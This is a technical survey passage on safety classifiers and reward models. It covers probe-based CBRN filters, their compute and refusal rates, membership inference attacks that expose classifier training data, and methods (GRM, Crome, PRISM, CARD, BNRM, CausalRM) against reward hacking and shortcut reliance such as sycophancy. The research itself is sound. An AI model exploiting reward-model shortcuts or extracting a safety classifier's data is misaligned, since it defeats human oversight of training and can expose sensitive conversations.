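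A probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, uses this difference. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of both classifiers' scores. Because the probe's alarms only lead to a second check, its threshold can be fairly low without many users noticing. The table compares the system's computation with that of Anthropic's previous design.

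| System | Computation relative to previous design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous design: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and language model together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

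The paper emphasizes that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in an earlier publication to 0.05%. But the researchers' version of the previous design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall came before the probe. The probe's main contribution is reducing computation. According to Anthropic, the first generation of these classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, and the new system increases it by about 1%.

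Verdict-writing models need more computation than token-scoring models to check a response while it is still being written. The Qwen Team simulated this kind of checking by giving its verdict-writing version the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a response of 1,024 tokens, that version processes 16,896 tokens, over 16 times as many as the token-scoring version. Saving the intermediate results for the earlier text would avoid much of the repetition.

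Reasoning before the verdict takes additional compute and time, and OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as hard to run on all of a platform's content. When OpenAI uses its internal equivalent, smaller classifiers first select what needs checking, and the check sometimes finishes after the user has received the response.

With one pass per label, a likelihood-based classifier would need ten passes to choose between "safe" and the nine categories of harmful prompt in Qwen3Guard's policy. It could work during generation by keeping a running total for each label, but the network would have to process every new token ten times.

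### Exposure of training data

Likelihood-based classifiers can also reveal more about their training data. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular text was in its training set. Hughes, Goldberg and colleagues point out in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* that safety classifiers' training data can include sensitive material, such as conversations about self-harm.

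In *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine public datasets and ran the same attacks on each. The strongest attack that used only the output probabilities and the correct label had an AUROC of 0.81 against label-first models and 0.62 against discriminative classifiers, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The main reason is that a label-first model is trained to give its training texts high likelihoods, and its raw scores reveal those likelihoods. Suppose a training text has log-likelihoods of −200 under "harmful" and −203 under "harmless", and a similar new text has −240 and −243. With equal priors, both texts have a 95% probability of being harmful, because only the difference of 3 matters. But the training text's raw scores are 40 higher, which is a sign that the model was trained on it. Developers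 can return only the probabilities, as Makroo and colleagues recommend, but the AUROC of 0.81 shows that probabilities alone can still reveal a lot.

How much a model exposes its training texts depends as much on how the developer uses it as on how it learned. In a separate comparison of large models, the strongest attack had an AUROC of 0.77 against a label-first model and 0.55 against a label-last model that predicted the label in one pass. The AUROC rose to 0.95 when the label-last model instead scored the whole text once with each label. The model had memorized its training texts in both cases, but the one-pass method hardly exposed this.

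Makroo and colleagues didn't test deployed safety filters, which often show the user only whether a request went through. An attacker would learn less from that than from probabilities. The risk is greater when a company publishes its classifier or offers it as a service that returns scores.

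## Can the two kinds be combined, or the weakness repaired another way?

Adding a generative objective to a reward model's training has improved its accuracy on new kinds of data, but there is little evidence that it stops the model from relying on shortcuts. Developers can also improve a scalar reward model's accuracy by changing its training data or loss, usually with almost no extra computation when the model is in use. Some of these repairs require developers to list the shortcuts in advance. Others instead depend on assumptions about how shortcuts differ from core features, and they have improved accuracy only slightly on pairs where style points to the wrong response.

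### Early hybrids

In 2003, Raina and colleagues built a hybrid classifier for newsgroup messages, which have a subject line and a body. They fitted naive Bayes to the words of each part, and then trained only a few weights discriminatively, to set how much each part counts:

$$\text{log-odds} = b_0 + \sum_r b_r \log \frac{p(x_r \mid y=1)}{p(x_r \mid y=0)}$$

Here $x_r$ is the text of part $r$ and $b_r$ is its weight. The weights compensate for naive Bayes's tendency to count related evidence repeatedly. Suppose the subject line contributes +2 to the log-odds and a long, repetitive body contributes −6. With a weight of 0.2, the body contributes only −1.2, and the subject line outweighs it. The hybrid could make fewer errors than either naive Bayes or a purely discriminative classifier.

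Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006) made the mixture adjustable. Their hybrid connects the two sets of parameters that Minka had distinguished, $\theta$ for the labels and $\tilde\theta$ for the inputs, by penalizing the distance between them. Training maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid x, \theta) + \log p(x \mid \tilde\theta) - \frac{\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A very small $\sigma$ forces the two sets to be equal, which gives a generative model, and a very large one gives a discriminative model. When only some of the training images had labels, an intermediate value worked best.

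### Joint energy-based models

An ordinary neural classifier gives each label a score $f(x)[y]$, and the softmax uses only the differences between scores. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the overall level of the scores as well, to represent how probable the input is:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

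Scores of 2 and 0 give the first label a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 12 and 10. But $p(x)$ is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as high for the input with the higher scores.

Training minimizes $-\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$, the same loss used for a label-last model. The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible images, which no one can compute, so each training update generates sample images in 20 small, noisy steps and then raises the scores of real images relative to those samples.

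The resulting model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalization, a standard component. That change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the model on $p(x \mid y)$ instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. They explain that each class then has its own unknown constant, so scores for different classes aren't comparable. Language models avoid this problem because they compute exact probabilities.

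The joint model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where an ordinary network was badly overconfident. It also resisted adversarial changes better than an ordinary network, although for many sizes of change it was less robust than networks trained on adversarial examples. When $p(x)$ was used to detect unfamiliar images, its AUROC on photographs of house numbers was 0.67, which was better than a normalizing flow's 0.05 but worse than the 0.93 from using an ordinary classifier's confidence.

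Training was slow and regularly diverged, so the researchers had to restart it with different settings. They didn't test the hybrid on data where a spurious feature's relation to the label changed, so the results don't show whether it avoids shortcuts.

### A reward model that keeps predicting text

The head of a scalar reward model usually starts from random parameters, and early in training its errors can distort useful features inside the pretrained language model. To prevent this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original output layer next to the new head and trained both:

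$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable. This model, called GRM, still gets its score from the head, so it is a scalar reward model and needs one forward pass per response.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison with a newer language model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent. The Gemma 2B rows come from the original paper and the Gemma 2 2B rows from the later one.

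| Base model | Training pairs | Loss | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | Bradley-Terry | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
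| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | With text loss | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | Bradley-Terry | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | With text loss | 78.9 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

With the older model, the text loss raises scores by 6–8 points on HHH-Alignment, more than on held-out pairs, so it adds effective robustness there. With the newer model, the gain on HHH-Alignment is less than 2 points, about the same as on held-out pairs. In the GRAM experiments, adding a text loss helped a larger scalar model but hurt a smaller one.

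The text loss also reduced overoptimization. Yang and colleagues used reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to pick the best of up to 405 responses. The gold score of the picks rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning, the gold score soon fell with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM.

RM-Bench tests reliance on style more directly, because style favours the worse response in its hard pairs. Duan and colleagues found that a plain scalar model based on Gemma 2B ranked 33.6% of these pairs correctly, and GRM 32.0%. On the easy pairs, where style favours the better response, the plain model scored 76.4% and GRM 78.6%. The text loss therefore didn't reduce the reliance on style.

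### Why did the text loss help here but not with online comments?

When Li and colleagues added text prediction to a classifier of online comments, its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Pretraining may explain part of the difference between this result and GRM's. Their classifier started from random parameters and had no existing features to protect, whereas GRM starts from a language model that already has features useful for telling good answers from bad. If this explanation is right, the text loss should help most when there are few preference pairs, because a small dataset gives the model less chance to relearn what training has damaged. The evidence is mixed. Gemma 2B gained more with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000 on three of the four tests, but the newer model gained more with 400,000 on three of the four.

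The two experiments also measured different kinds of shift. HHH-Alignment and RewardBench mostly test new subjects and sources, while worst-group accuracy measures performance when a shortcut predicts the wrong label. The text loss didn't help reward models on the hard pairs of RM-Bench either, which resemble the second case. Predicting text may therefore preserve knowledge useful in new domains without stopping the model from relying on shortcuts, which would make the two results consistent.

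GRM also differs in applying its text loss only to chosen responses, so the loss may teach the model what good answers look like as well as protect its pretrained features. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same loss to ordinary text unrelated to the preference data. If the benefit remained, it would come from protecting the pretrained features.

### Writing a critique before the score

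Ankner and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid that writes a critique before a linear head scores the response. It improved accuracy on RewardBench, but it is slower than an ordinary scalar model because it has to generate the critique first.

The quality of the critiques matters. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques by other language models to the preference data. For a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%. With a 35-billion-parameter base model, the weak critiques did no harm on these questions (73.9%, compared with 71.8% without critiques). It is hard to generalize from these gains because the LLaMA-7B model without critiques scored only 20% on the chat questions, far below chance.

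### Changing the training pairs

Crome, a Google DeepMind method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds new training pairs without changing the scalar model's design. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen response, which trains the reward model to be sensitive to that attribute.

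A second set of pairs teaches it what to ignore. Crome takes two answers and places them under an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so the correct result is a tie, even if one is longer or better formatted. For a difference in reward of $\Delta$, the loss on such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that rewards length therefore has a higher loss, even though nobody labelled length as a problem.

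With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised a scalar model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on shortcuts, scored 83.5% overall and beat Crome on the hard chat questions.

In one experiment with Crome, a smaller open model wrote the new training pairs, and the reward model compared two responses directly. Crome raised accuracy on the rewritten inputs of *reWordBench* from 60.0% to 67.9%, but it also raised accuracy on the original RewardBench questions from 80.6% to 85.2%. More than half of the 7.9-point gain on rewritten inputs therefore reflects a better reward model in general, and the rest reflects a smaller loss from rewording.

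Srivastava and colleagues also had Crome and an ordinary reward model each pick the best of several responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 candidates, Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%, and the rest were ties. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Srivastava and colleagues take these gains as evidence of robustness to rare shortcuts, which are more likely to appear among many candidates. But if we leave out ties, Crome won about 67% of comparisons in both cases, so by this measure its advantage didn't grow with more candidates.

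### Penalizing shortcuts by name

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from a list of suspected shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, measures length and vocabulary with simple rules, and asks GPT-4o to rate attributes such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. It then changes the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways:

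$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar the two responses' shortcut features are, from close to 0 when they differ greatly to close to 1 when they are similar. The model needs a larger reward gap to get the same loss on pairs with similar shortcut features, so it learns more from pairs that the shortcuts can't explain. The last term penalizes any correlation between the reward and a shortcut feature $\Phi_j$ across a batch of responses.

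The kernel probably has only a small effect, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. With a reward gap of 1, it can increase the training signal from a pair by at most about 7%. The correlation penalty is more direct, but it applies to justified correlations as well as harmful ones. If longer answers are better for some prompts, the penalty still discourages the model from scoring them higher. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the attributes they extract, and penalizing a correlation with helpfulness would work against the purpose of the reward model.

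PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for GRM and 84.7% for an ordinary scalar model of the same size. On RM-Bench, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet it ranked only 46.9% of the hard pairs correctly, slightly fewer than a GRM model (48.6%). The gap between that score and its 90.6% on the easy pairs shows that style still strongly influenced its rankings. This may be because the hard pairs also differ in formatting, which is not among the features that PRISM is described as measuring.

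### Modelling the hidden factors of a response

A third group of methods brings generative modelling into the reward model. These methods assume that a few hidden factors underlie each response, only some of which relate to quality, and are designed to base the reward on those alone.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes CARD, the method that comes closest to modelling the input. CARD trains a variational autoencoder to compress each text into a short code and reconstruct the text from it. One part of the code may vary with a known shortcut, while a penalty keeps the other part independent of that shortcut. A small network learns to predict preferences from the independent part alone.

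In one test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data weakened or reversed this pattern. At the worst setting, an ordinary reward model was 31% accurate and CARD was 60% accurate. A reward model that used the whole compressed code, including the part related to the shortcut, reached 55%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the compressed code, not from separating its two parts. CARD's 60% isn't far above guessing, and the reward models were small networks on top of BERT.

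Ng and colleagues also prove that one can find the right factors without knowing the shortcut, if several people label the data and each shortcut is absent from at least one person's judgements. If all the labellers prefer long answers, the method will treat length as part of quality. The experiments test only the version where the shortcut is known in advance.

The Bayesian non-negative reward model, or BNRM, which Duan and colleagues introduced, needs no such information. It writes the reward as

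$$r = \sum_k \theta_k\, \Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in the response and $\Phi_k$ is how much that factor counts in general. Neither can be negative, and the training objective favours values near zero, so only a few factors affect each reward. The paper calls this a generative process, but what it generates is the preference, not the text. In the statistical sense, BNRM is still discriminative.

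With 40,000 training pairs, BNRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 83.6% for Gemma 2B and from 84.2% to 87.8% for the newer model. Adding GRM's text loss brought no further benefit. On RM-Bench, BNRM scored 60.4% overall, compared with 57.3% for the plain scalar model, but nearly all of that gain came from safety questions. On the hard pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 34% to about 36%, judging by the reported averages. As with PRISM, style still misled the model despite the low correlation with length.

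*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which also works without a list of shortcuts. CausalRM splits the language model's internal summary of a response into two codes and trains a decoder to reconstruct the summary from both. The reward depends on only one code. CausalRM also trains a second head to predict preferences from the other code, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail.

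This last step has a weakness in principle. Shortcuts also predict preferences in the training data, so removing all predictive information from the unused code pushes them into the code that determines the reward. Another part of the loss limits how much information that code can carry, but a simple shortcut requires very little.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a direct test. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then evaluated the models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. On familiar kinds of data, the ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, while CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it, lost 4.0 points, so the limit may account for most of the protection. It isn't clear why the limit would remove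 a cue that was so useful in training.

### What each method must know in advance

Developers rarely know all the shortcuts in their data. Likelihood-based classifiers are attractive mainly because they might not require that knowledge. The methods in this section differ in how much of it they require.

| Method | Needed in advance | What it learns to generate or reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Nothing about shortcuts | Chosen responses |
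| Crome | Attributes of a good answer, which a language model supplies | Nothing |
| PRISM | A list of shortcuts and a way to measure each | Nothing |
| CARD, as tested | A label for the shortcut | The text |
| BNRM | Nothing about shortcuts | Nothing beyond the preference |
| CausalRM | Nothing about shortcuts | The language model's internal summary of the text |

The paraphrase training in *reWordBench* falls in between, since it needs rewrites that keep the meaning but no list of the features that change.

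Crome has the most useful kind of requirement, because saying what makes an answer good is easier than listing everything that might accompany a good answer by accident. Its weakness is that it relies on a language model to write the new pairs. If that model overlooks an attribute or improves answers in a recognizable style, the reward model can learn to overlook the same attribute or to reward the style.

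All the methods in the table except Crome and PRISM add components to the network, but scoring a response still takes about one pass through it. A class-conditional reward model would need two passes, so it would have to be clearly more robust than these repairs to justify the extra computation. None of these papers includes such a model in its comparisons.
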